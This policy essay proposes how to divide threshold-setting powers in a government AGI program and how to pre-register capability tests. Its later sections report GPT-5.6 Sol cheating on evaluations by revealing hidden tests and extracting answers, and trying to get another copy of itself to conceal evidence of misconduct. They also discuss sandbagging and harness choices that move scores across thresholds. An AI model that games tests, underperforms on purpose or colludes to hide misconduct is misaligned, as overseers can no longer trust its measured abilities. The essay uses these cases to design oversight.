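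A government AGI program would still have a rival, but the competitor would be another state. The argument that program leaders should set thresholds because they see intelligence about rivals should be tested against the missile estimates of the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had favored the highest figures. Program leaders who read the intelligence and want their program to continue face the same temptation to favor high estimates of a rival's progress.

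Leaders may also keep racing after they learn that their rival is behind. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, also oversaw the mission that followed the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. By the end of 1944, that mission had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because the reason for his work was gone, and he is the only scientist known to have resigned over this. The project continued against a different enemy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race if they find that they can't build AGI safely. The Manhattan Project suggests that leaders will find it hard to stop even when the rival has dropped out.

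Secrecy would make drift harder to notice. Journalists caught Anthropic's dropped promise because the old and new policies were public. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the industry's disregard for AI risk, he could publicly explain why, and the company's chief executive soon published an essay calling for AI development to be paced, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. A scientist who explained such a resignation from a classified program might go to prison. Government departments can also restrict companies, but they are unlikely to restrict their own president's program in the same way. In June 2026, two Anthropic models went offline days after their launch because the Commerce Department, citing national security, had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them, according to AFP's *Anthropic launches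 powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*.

A government should be especially careful about copying the companies' clauses on competitors. Anthropic has to delay a dangerous model that lacks a strong safety argument if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. A company can at least buy access to its rivals' products and test them, but a state can almost never have clear evidence that a secret foreign program is far behind. The same clause would therefore hardly ever require a government program to delay.

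## Dividing the powers among legislature, technical body and leadership

A government can divide the five powers, letting one body choose the acceptable risk while others translate that risk into a capability threshold, measure the model, decide what follows from the result, and revise the threshold. Economists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a superior must decide whether to delegate a choice to a better-informed subordinate, knowing that their goals differ slightly.

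### When discretion pays

If the legislature asks program leaders for advice and then sets the threshold alone, the leaders' conflict of interest distorts the advice. Suppose the leaders want a higher threshold than the legislature does. If legislators take their recommendation at face value, the leaders will recommend a higher threshold than the evidence supports. If legislators adjust the figure downward, the leaders will raise it further to compensate. Eventually legislators can believe only vague advice, which lacks the detail that made the leaders worth consulting.

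Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking for advice with handing over the decision, which Foerster and Habermacher describe as a choice between losing information and losing control. He found that the person in charge does better by handing over the decision, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to that person's own uncertainty.

*Informational control and organizational design* counters this result by arguing that seeking advice can be better than delegating if the person in charge can limit how precisely the expert learns the facts. That option is of little use here because a government can hide test questions from the builders but can't stop them from learning about their own model.

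Dessein also found cases in which it is best to delegate to an intermediary. In a version from 2000, he explained that this can limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication. A technical body could be such an intermediary if its members want the model less than the builders do but are close enough to them in training and outlook that engineers will talk to them frankly. A body of only the program's opponents might therefore learn less than a more mixed one.

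He found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, partly because people who expect a veto shape their proposals to survive it. This is a good argument against sending every technical detail to the legislature for approval, but a weak one against a veto on restarting a halted training run, because that is when the builders' interests are likely to be furthest from the public's.

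A superior can let a subordinate choose from a permitted range, an arrangement the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed in *On the Theory of Delegation*. The range should be wider the more closely their interests agree. A legislature can apply this to capability thresholds by setting a ceiling for each one and letting someone else choose a level below it.

### A worked example

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures a dangerous ability, and the right threshold is the level at which risk would reach the legislature's limit. Nobody knows that level when the law passes. The cost of a wrong threshold is the square of the miss, so a threshold 20 points out costs four times as much as one 10 points out. On average,

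expected loss = (typical error)² + (bias)².

The typical error is the standard deviation of the holder's honest mistakes, and the bias is how far the holder would move the threshold even with perfect knowledge. All figures in the table are invented.

| Who sets the threshold | Typical error | Bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in statute | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Technical body | 6 | 3 | 36 + 9 = 45 |
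| Leadership, early in the program | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Leadership, with a model close to the threshold | 0 | 15 | 225 |

Early on, leadership is the best choice because the benefit of its knowledge far outweighs the harm from its bias. Once a model is close to the threshold, leadership becomes the worst choice, even though it knows as much as before. The technical body, though never perfect, is then the best of the three.

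Leadership does worse than the technical body once its bias passes the square root of 45, or about 6.7 points, but worse than the fixed rule only once its bias passes 10. A government that waited until leaders were clearly doing worse than the fixed rule would therefore have waited too long.

It is simpler for the law to give the technical body the power to set thresholds from the start than to give it to leadership and transfer it later. Nobody can observe when leadership's bias reaches 6.7 points, and the leaders would have the most say in whether to transfer the power. Starting with the body adds 29 points of loss to each early decision (45 instead of 16) but removes 180 from each late one (45 instead of 225). On these figures, the body is the better choice for the whole program if more than about 14 percent of the decisions come late.

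The body's advantage can disappear too. If it came to share the builders' outlook and its bias rose from 3 to 8, its expected loss would be 36 + 64 = 100, no better than the fixed rule's. Its loss would also be about 100 if its bias stayed at 3 but the builders withheld enough information to raise its typical error to about 9.5, so giving the body authority without access to that information would achieve little.

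A ceiling helps whoever holds the power. Suppose that in the late stage the right level is equally likely to be 40 or 60. A fixed rule of 50 always misses by 10 and loses 100, as before. Leaders with a bias of 15 would choose 55 or 75 and lose 225 each time. A ceiling of 60 wouldn't stop them from choosing 55 when the right level is 40, but they would have to choose 60 when the right level is 60, and would then lose nothing. Their average loss would fall to 112.5, which is still slightly worse than the fixed rule and much worse than the technical body. The ceiling would also halve the early loss, from 16 to 8.

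### What the example leaves out

For a program that could cause mass deaths, setting a threshold 10 points too high is worse than setting it 10 points too low, but squared error penalizes both equally. A threshold set too low wastes money and time, and perhaps a lead over a rival, while one set too high may let a disaster happen. Giving more weight to errors on the high side would increase the penalty for an upward bias and strengthen the case against late discretion for leaders. Someone who thinks losing to a rival would be a catastrophe would give more weight to errors on the low side. No version of the formula can settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

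The example also assumes that leaders know the right level exactly. In reality, they know more than outsiders about what their model can do, but not necessarily about how its abilities would lead to harm. Judging that depends partly on intelligence that other agencies hold.

The example also leaves out effort. People who have no say in a decision may stop gathering the information it needs, so a program that took every power from its engineers could know less about its own model. The example omits test-rigging, delay and legitimacy too, and it assumes that bias grows as a model nears the threshold. The companies' record gives some support for this assumption, since several of them loosened rules shortly before models reached them, but the same companies also took burdensome precautions. Nobody has measured the bias in points, so the example can illustrate how the trade-off works but not where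 any real program stands.

### Which power suits which holder

The example concerns only the power to translate risk into a threshold, so for the other powers it helps to ask what kind of task each involves. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini compared elected politicians, who want votes, with independent officials, who want to be thought competent. They concluded that officials are preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when it is uncertain whether the policymaker has the ability. For tasks that redistribute benefits, the answer was ambiguous and depended on how well someone could instruct the official.

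Their working paper gives a longer list of conditions. Politicians do better when the public's later preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when a good decision requires weighing several policies together and compensating the losers. They do worse when small, powerful interests have a lot at stake, and when a policy is prone to "time inconsistency", the temptation to abandon a sensible promise once it becomes hard to keep.

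Choosing the acceptable risk suits politicians because it needs little technical skill and imposes danger on some people for the benefit of others. Measuring a model is better suited to a technical body. It demands rare ability, a few contractors may have billions of dollars at stake in the result, and a promise to stop is much easier to make before training than to keep afterward. This time inconsistency affects legislators too, since they may be as eager as anyone to have the model once it is nearly finished. That is a reason for them to choose the acceptable risk before training begins.

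Alesina and Tabellini warn that politicians prefer to keep control of redistributive policies whether or not that serves the public. A legislature writing the rules for an AGI program may therefore keep the wrong decisions for itself. For example, it might fight to decide which districts get the data centers but let a committee decide how much risk is acceptable.

Some powers also work badly when different bodies hold them. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* finds that dividing control over several decisions can make an organization work better, unless the decisions complement one another. Setting a capability threshold and designing its test are complementary decisions, since "60 points" has no meaning until someone has chosen the questions and decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. The same body should therefore translate the acceptable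 risk into a threshold and measure models against it. Setting the acceptable risk is easier to separate, because legislators can state an acceptable probability of mass death without knowing how models will be tested.

Bester's paper also favors giving control to the party with the most at stake. In an AGI program, that party is the public, whose members can't sit on the program's board. The legislature is the nearest substitute that can make law, so this principle supports giving it control over the acceptable level of risk, but not over the tests.

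Legislators can choose the acceptable risk and still leave the technical body room for judgement. British nuclear regulation, which Koessler and colleagues describe, sets two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. For an AGI program, the legislature could set both limits and the technical body could judge what is practicable between them, which is another example of Holmström's permitted range. This would work only if the upper limit were low enough to constrain the program, and critics of the British approach complain that the standard between the limits is vague.

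Deciding how to divide a total risk among different harms is a power that drafters can easily overlook. American regulators used to limit the risk of a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but a launch with little risk from gas could now carry more risk from debris. This was a sensible simplification for rockets. In an AGI program, voters might not accept a higher risk of losing control of the model in exchange for a lower risk of terrorist misuse. The legislature should set separate limits for harms this different, and let the technical body divide each limit among the specific ways the harm could happen.

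### What experts said about who should decide

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* put 98 statements to experts in September and October 2024. Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran it. They invited 379 people and 166 took part, of whom 126 to 128 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. The table gives the average answers on a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

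| Who should set thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Companies alone | -1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risk. Under the joint arrangement, governments might set outer limits and let companies choose thresholds within them, which resembles a ceiling on the builders' discretion. The experts' average was almost zero, so as a group they neither supported nor opposed it.

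Almost all the experts surveyed agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. That statement had the second-highest average score in the survey (1.54), just behind the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The experts still wanted AI companies to provide input (1.12). These views are compatible because a developer can supply evidence without having a vote on the thresholds.

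Respondents gave accredited third parties a score of 1.28 for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, compared with 0.89 for state actors and 0.79 for the companies themselves. Public input into setting thresholds scored 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions, and some respondents worried that the public would lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That worry applies more to choosing a virology test than to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

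These answers apply only partly to a government AGI program, because the questions were about private companies separate from the state. When the state is the developer, "governments alone" means that the developer sets its own limits, the arrangement the experts disliked most. A check by "state actors" could mean that the program checks itself. Telling the government that a model has crossed a threshold, which the experts favored (1.04), would achieve nothing if the official who received the message ran the program. Their preference for also telling an independent public body (1.16) is more useful here.

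Unlike company directors, elected officials have a claim to decide public risks, so some of the experts' hostility to companies would not apply to a legislature. The survey did not separate legislatures from the executive, so it can't show whether the experts would have trusted one more than the other. The finding about conflicts of interest applies best to a government program, since it depends on what the builder wants, whoever owns it.

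The survey also has weaknesses. Most people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and people who favor thresholds may have been more willing to answer. The survey included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea. The results are a reasonable guide to what a group of informed people thought in 2024, before any company had reported a model at its highest danger level, but they are not evidence that stakeholder panels work. A panel that included companies and campaigners would also struggle to oversee a classified program because most of its members could not see the evidence.

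### A model charter

Proposals for AGI programs often assign the large decisions carefully but leave a small one unassigned. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a coalition of democracies led by the United States. The paper presents the draft as work in progress, with many details likely to be wrong. Under the draft, a two-thirds majority would agree on a responsible scaling policy, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. Members would need approval to train any model using more than 10^27 operations. The organization could change that threshold as algorithms improved. The draft does not list this change among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, and the United States alone would hold 52 percent of the votes.

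The United States might be able to meet even the two-thirds threshold alone. Under the draft treaty, companies can buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 percent open to later investors, and the organization counted only voting shares, the American portion would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding countries to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

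The charter below is a suggested design for a national program, meant to avoid such gaps. It does not describe any existing program's rules. It assumes a technical body of five members with a quorum of three, and splits two of the five powers because stopping and tightening should be easier than restarting and loosening.

| Power | Holder | Who is consulted | Who can override | If there is no quorum, or the parties disagree |
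|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the acceptable risk | Legislature | Technical body, intelligence agencies, the public | Only a later statute | The existing limit continues. If there is none, training cannot start |
| Translate it into capability thresholds | Technical body, three votes | Builders, intelligence agencies, outside scientists | Legislature, by statute | The existing threshold continues. A model with no threshold cannot be trained |
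| Measure the model | The body's staff, with accredited outside testers | Builders, who may comment and request one retest | Nobody may change a result | Staff keep testing without a vote. A late or unresolved test counts as a crossing |
| Order a halt | Program leadership, or any two members of the body | Nobody beforehand | The body, by the vote needed to lift a halt | The halt stands. A sole remaining member can order one |
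| Accept a safety case and lift a halt | Technical body, four votes | Builders, dissenting staff, reviewers assigned to argue against | Legislature, by statute | Training stays stopped |
| Lower a threshold | Technical body, three votes | Builders | Legislature, by statute | The existing threshold continues, but leadership may apply a stricter one |
| Raise a threshold to correct an error | Technical body, four votes, with written evidence | Builders, outside scientists | Legislature, within a fixed period | The old threshold continues |

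The last row covers only corrections. The legislature decides whether to accept more danger, and if builders present such a decision as a correction, they have to persuade four people outside the program that the evidence supports the change.

Under this arrangement, program leadership can stop work at once, apply stricter limits than the technical body requires, run its own tests and choose which safeguards to build, but it can't declare its own model safe. This division of powers follows from the worked example, where the leaders' knowledge was valuable throughout and only their preference for a higher threshold did harm.

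An override would be more complicated in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Blocking a higher threshold would therefore take a new law, which the president could veto. If Congress wants more control, it can provide that no increase takes effect until a law approves it, but this would slow honest corrections.

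The rule that training stays stopped when the technical body cannot act is the hardest to defend, because a hostile legislature could close the program by keeping seats empty. Requiring the legislature to vote on each nominee by a fixed date would partly address this, since legislators who wanted to stop the program that way would have to vote against nominees on the record.

The charter gives the president no emergency power to lift a halt. A government that insists on one could make it expire after 30 days, require the president to sign a statement of the estimated risk, and send that statement to cleared legislators before training resumes. A president who believed that a rival was about to reach AGI would probably get around an absolute ban, for example by dismissing the body's members if the law allowed it. A limited power would at least produce a record of how much danger the president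 had accepted and on what evidence. But 30 days may be long enough to finish the training run that worried the body, so the power would be safer if it allowed only a stated amount of further training and did not allow the resulting model to be used.

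## Registering thresholds before training begins

Under the charter, a threshold stays in force until four members of the technical body agree to raise it. This rule protects little unless everyone can later verify what the threshold was, which test it referred to and when the body chose it. To create that record, the program pre-registers its thresholds, tests and scoring rules with an outside party before training starts, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they treat the first patient.

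### Why a line drawn early is worth more

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why governments abandon sensible plans, a problem known as time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. If they expect the government to give in, they build on the plain, and once the houses are standing the government does better by paying for the dams. Its aims and its knowledge of floods haven't changed, but the plan is no longer the best choice because people built houses expecting the government to abandon it.

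A halt threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a finished model is worth 100 to a country but brings an expected harm of 60 without safeguards. Safeguards developed alongside the model would cost 10 and cut the harm to 5, but nobody can add them afterward. Builders who expect the halt to be enforced develop the safeguards, and the country gains 100 − 10 − 5 = 85. Builders who expect a waiver skip them to save time. When their model reaches the threshold, a waiver gives the country 100 − 60 = 40 and a halt gives it nothing, so the official in charge grants the waiver. The country ends up with 45 less than if the builders had expected the halt to be enforced.

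The figures in this example are invented. The official in it is neither biased nor careless, so replacing program leaders with more public-spirited ones would not solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years. AI thresholds will need correcting sooner, but a simple, dated rule would still make departures obvious.

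Setting the threshold before training also makes the result better evidence. Someone who sets it after seeing the results can choose among several defensible tests and scoring methods. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and each method has an even chance of placing it below. If the builders can try five independent methods and report one, they have a chance of 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 percent, of finding at least one that clears the model. Methods applied to the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but an outsider who sees only the reported method can't tell how many others the builders tried. Compton's three-in-a-million limit has this defect because it became public together with the result.

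Tests registered before training are chosen with less knowledge, so some will turn out to be poor. They can still be corrected, and registration lets outsiders see that a correction came after the result and judge it more strictly. Registration does not make anyone keep a promise, so enforcement has to come from the halt and from the body that controls it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its published commitment to define the next level's tests in advance.

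### What an entry contains

The example below uses invented values and a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for public models, mostly on software tasks. A harness is the software that gives a model a test and controls what the model can remember between steps.

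| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Planned compute | 3 × 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Predicted scores | Time horizon of 40 hours, with an 80 percent chance of a result between 20 and 80 |
| Test versions | Version 3 of the task suite and its analysis code, with the questions sealed |
| Effort to draw out ability | Two harnesses, every reasoning setting, six attempts per task, and a copy retrained to reveal hidden abilities |
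| Scoring rules | Cheating counts as failure. If counting it differently would cross a threshold, the test is unresolved |
| Reporting threshold | 48 hours |
| Halt threshold | 160 hours |
| Grader | The technical body's staff, with a named outside tester |
| Consequence | At 48 hours, a report within a day. At 160 hours, training and its funding stop until the body accepts a safety case |

The entry should include planned compute because the predictions depend on it, and because builders could otherwise extend a run whose early results looked safe. Companies have tended to leave the last row blank. When Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed their frameworks in 2025, only xAI's specified the tests it would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would trigger which response.

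The natural deadline is the first of her checkpoints, just before the main training run. The board must approve a safety case then anyway, and it could refuse to consider one without a complete entry. At the later checkpoints, the body would compare the model with the entry. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, "before training" received the least support of six possible times for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. That is reasonable, since there is no model to test yet. At this stage, the program registers a forecast and a plan for checking it.

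Each new run needs a new entry, and the builders will write it knowing how the last model scored. They could therefore raise a threshold a little with every model and register each increase properly. To prevent this, the thresholds should carry over automatically to each new entry, so that only the compute, predictions and testing arrangements are new. Changing a threshold would then require the separate amendment procedure.

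### Who holds the register

The technical body should hold the register, and the legislature's auditor should keep a second copy. The builders can't hold it, and they should have no power to edit what the holders may read. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the danger, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR published it. METR (2026) reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on confidential information. It warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

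The other evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. A government program could go further and classify everything. The statute should therefore guarantee both holders an unredacted copy, whatever the public sees.

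A holder can seal an entry with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a different string. Publishing the string on the day of registration lets a cleared reader check years later that the entry is the original, without disclosing a classified threshold. If the entry is short, someone could compute the string for every round number of hours until one matched. Adding a long random sequence to the document before computing the hash prevents this. The holder should also number the entries and accept only one per training run, so that builders can't register several contradictory entries and later reveal whichever one suited them.

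The test questions in each entry should stay hidden from the builders too, because they could use them to train the model to do well or badly. The builders do need to know the thresholds and the scoring rules, since a threshold can't influence their work if they don't know it.

### How scoring moves a model across a line

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On some tasks it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

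| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

With the thresholds in the example entry, the first result would allow training to continue, the second would require a report, and the third would stop the program. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

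METR's standard rule predated Sol, so nobody could suspect METR of choosing it to suit the result. But that rule gives the lowest figure, and underestimating is the less cautious error when a high score signals danger. Counting cheating as success would also be wrong, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the task. The example entry therefore treats the test as unresolved when the choice of rule would decide the outcome. Under the charter, builders may ask for one retest, and a test that remains unresolved counts as a crossing. The register should also set a reporting threshold for how often a model cheats, since breaking out of a test's rules can itself be a dangerous ability.

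The harness mattered almost as much when GPT-6 Astra attempted ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. A halt threshold of 80 percent would have stopped the program only under the second harness.

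A model can score lower with more reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning and 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort. The example entry therefore requires tests at every reasoning setting.

OpenAI had already argued for a different harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The argument is good, since OpenAI uses these settings in its own products. But the company looked for faults in the harness because the score disappointed it. In a government program, the disappointing score would be a high one, and builders would look just as hard for reasons to prefer a harness that lowered it, and might find good ones.

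ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but people sometimes quote the results without them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many people had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. An entry for a halt threshold should name at least two harnesses and use the higher score, because the danger depends on the best performance anyone can get from the model.

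Changes to the test itself can have similar effects. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent. A correction of that size would lower a reading of 190 hours to 152, below a halt threshold of 160. METR (2026) also estimated that different conventions for timing the human experts could shift the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. A program's builders might have honest reasons for such changes, as METR did, so the entry should include the analysis code as well as the questions.

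A threshold of "160 hours" also means little until the entry names the kind of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark results with the work AI agents do inside companies. He calculated that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures more than 30 times longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. A threshold based on real work would be more relevant to automated AI research, but it would be crossed much later than a benchmark threshold with the same number of hours, and the builders would supply the data. A program could register both, each with its own level.

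### How far below the halt to set the report

Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report regularly, at each step up in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The reports would go to project leadership, an internal audit team and a team that monitors risk. A drafter should add the technical body as an outside recipient. She gives no number for the gap between the reporting and halt thresholds, but a drafter can calculate one from the pace of progress and the interval between tests.

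Let H be the halt threshold, t the months between tests and d the months in which ability doubles. A model just below the reporting threshold at one test must not be past the halt threshold at the next, so

reporting threshold ≤ H ÷ 2^(t/d).

Suppose the halt threshold is 160 hours, roughly one person's working month, ability doubles every four months, and tests take place every three. Four months is the doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's earlier results. Then

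160 ÷ 2^(3/4) = 160 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 95 hours.

The reporting threshold must be at most 95 hours. If the model's true ability may be twice the estimate, the maximum falls to about 48 hours. The table gives the maximum for other intervals, with the figure that allows for a twofold underestimate in brackets.

| Months between tests | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
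| 1 | 135 hours (67) | 113 hours (57) |
| 3 | 95 hours (48) | 57 hours (28) |
| 6 | 57 hours (28) | 20 hours (10) |

The faster column is a realistic possibility. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that an earlier estimate had been lower partly because it left out unreleased models. A government program that used its own models for research could speed up in the same way. Its register should therefore cover models used only internally, and the technical body should recalculate the reporting threshold whenever the doubling time changes.

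A threshold of 95 hours guarantees only one test while the model is between the two lines, and that test could come the day before the model reaches 160 hours. If the builders need two months' notice to prepare a safety case, the exponent becomes 5/4 and the threshold falls to 67 hours, or 34 with the allowance for error. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and a two-week delay alone would lower the threshold from 95 hours to 87.

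The halt can also come late, because a model that crosses the 160-hour threshold just after a test could reach 269 hours before the next one. If the danger begins at 160 hours, the halt threshold should be 95 hours and the reporting threshold 57. More frequent tests would narrow these gaps, and Hastings-Woodhouse's compute steps help because they bring a test forward when the program trains faster than planned.

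The formula assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated over a range where difficulty rises slowly will exaggerate later progress and make the buffer wider than necessary. If there is another such range among longer tasks, the formula would underestimate progress there and make the buffer too narrow, and hardly any data exist on those tasks.

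The scarcity of long tasks is a serious problem for this example. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR added the warning on the same day as its result for Claude Mythos Preview, so the strongest models had already reached the limit of what it could measure. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In November it added much longer ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". To time one 160-hour task properly, a tester has to pay more than one expert for a month each. A threshold of 160 hours cannot yet be measured well, and neither can a reporting threshold of 95 or 48 hours.

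An entry should count as incomplete if no available test can reliably measure capability at its halt threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and treat clear evidence that good tests will not arrive soon as grounds for pausing work on more capable models. A milder rule would lower the halt threshold to the highest level the test can measure, which was 16 hours on METR's earlier suite. Even this rule would require a safety case before the program could further train almost any current frontier model. The program's supporters would rightly object that a gap in measurement is not evidence of danger, but without such a rule the program could pass 160 hours without anyone knowing.

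### What registration did in medicine and psychology

Like the builders of AGI systems, researchers in other fields have long been tempted to choose a measure after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two showed a significant benefit.

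Comparing two periods can't isolate the cause of the fall from 57 to 8 percent. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved, which left new drugs less room to do better. But about half the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which supports registration as an explanation. Without a registered outcome, researchers might have reported that benefit as the main result.

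In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from the same period. A journal reviews the plan for a registered report and accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data, so they have less to gain from a positive result. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the 152 ordinary papers and 44 percent of the 71 registered reports. Comparing papers from the same period avoids the problem of changes over time, but researchers chose which format to use, and those with doubtful hypotheses may have preferred registered reports. Many of the registered reports were also attempts to repeat earlier findings, though the figure was still only 50 percent among those that were not.

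For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in 2015 against their registered plans or protocols. On average, papers correctly reported 76 percent of the registered main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about serious errors in 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of those letters. Some editors and researchers disputed the team's judgments. Because COMPare compared each paper directly with its own plan, it is strong evidence that registration alone does not stop researchers from switching measures. It can't show how much switching registration prevented.

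Together the three studies suggest that registration makes it harder to find the result one wants, provided someone checks. In an AGI program the builders want a low score, so honest registration should produce more threshold crossings than letting them choose their scoring afterward. None of the studies tested whether registration makes a product safer, and nobody has run a comparable study on AI developers. COMPare showed that even the editors of leading journals often let discrepancies pass, so the technical body should have a legal duty to compare every result with its registered entry and list the differences in its decision.

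### When the entry turns out to be wrong

Some dangerous abilities will not be in any entry because nobody thought of them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers and may appear abruptly. Staff who see an unlisted ability that could contribute to a harm named in the statute should have to report it within a day. Training should then stop until the technical body has set a threshold for that ability, since the charter allows no training without one. The duty should be limited to harms named in the statute because models often surprise people harmlessly, and a broader duty would give the body too many reports to handle. If managers dismiss a report, the employee could use a procedure Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical disagreement.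 She would let a surrogate present the case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

A threshold that the body sets this way comes after the evidence, so it lacks the main advantage of registration. The register should mark it as late. The body should err on the low side, and the builders should have to meet the full standard of proof to raise it.

Models may also underperform on purpose, a behavior called sandbagging. GPT-5.6 Sol did not demonstrably do this, but METR observed it reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. Registering a predicted range means that a score below it is treated as a discrepancy someone must explain, rather than as good news. When this happens, the body should treat the model as if it had scored at the top of the range until testers have retrained a copy to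 bring out hidden abilities and tested it again. In the example entry, a result of 10 hours would count as 80 and trigger a report.

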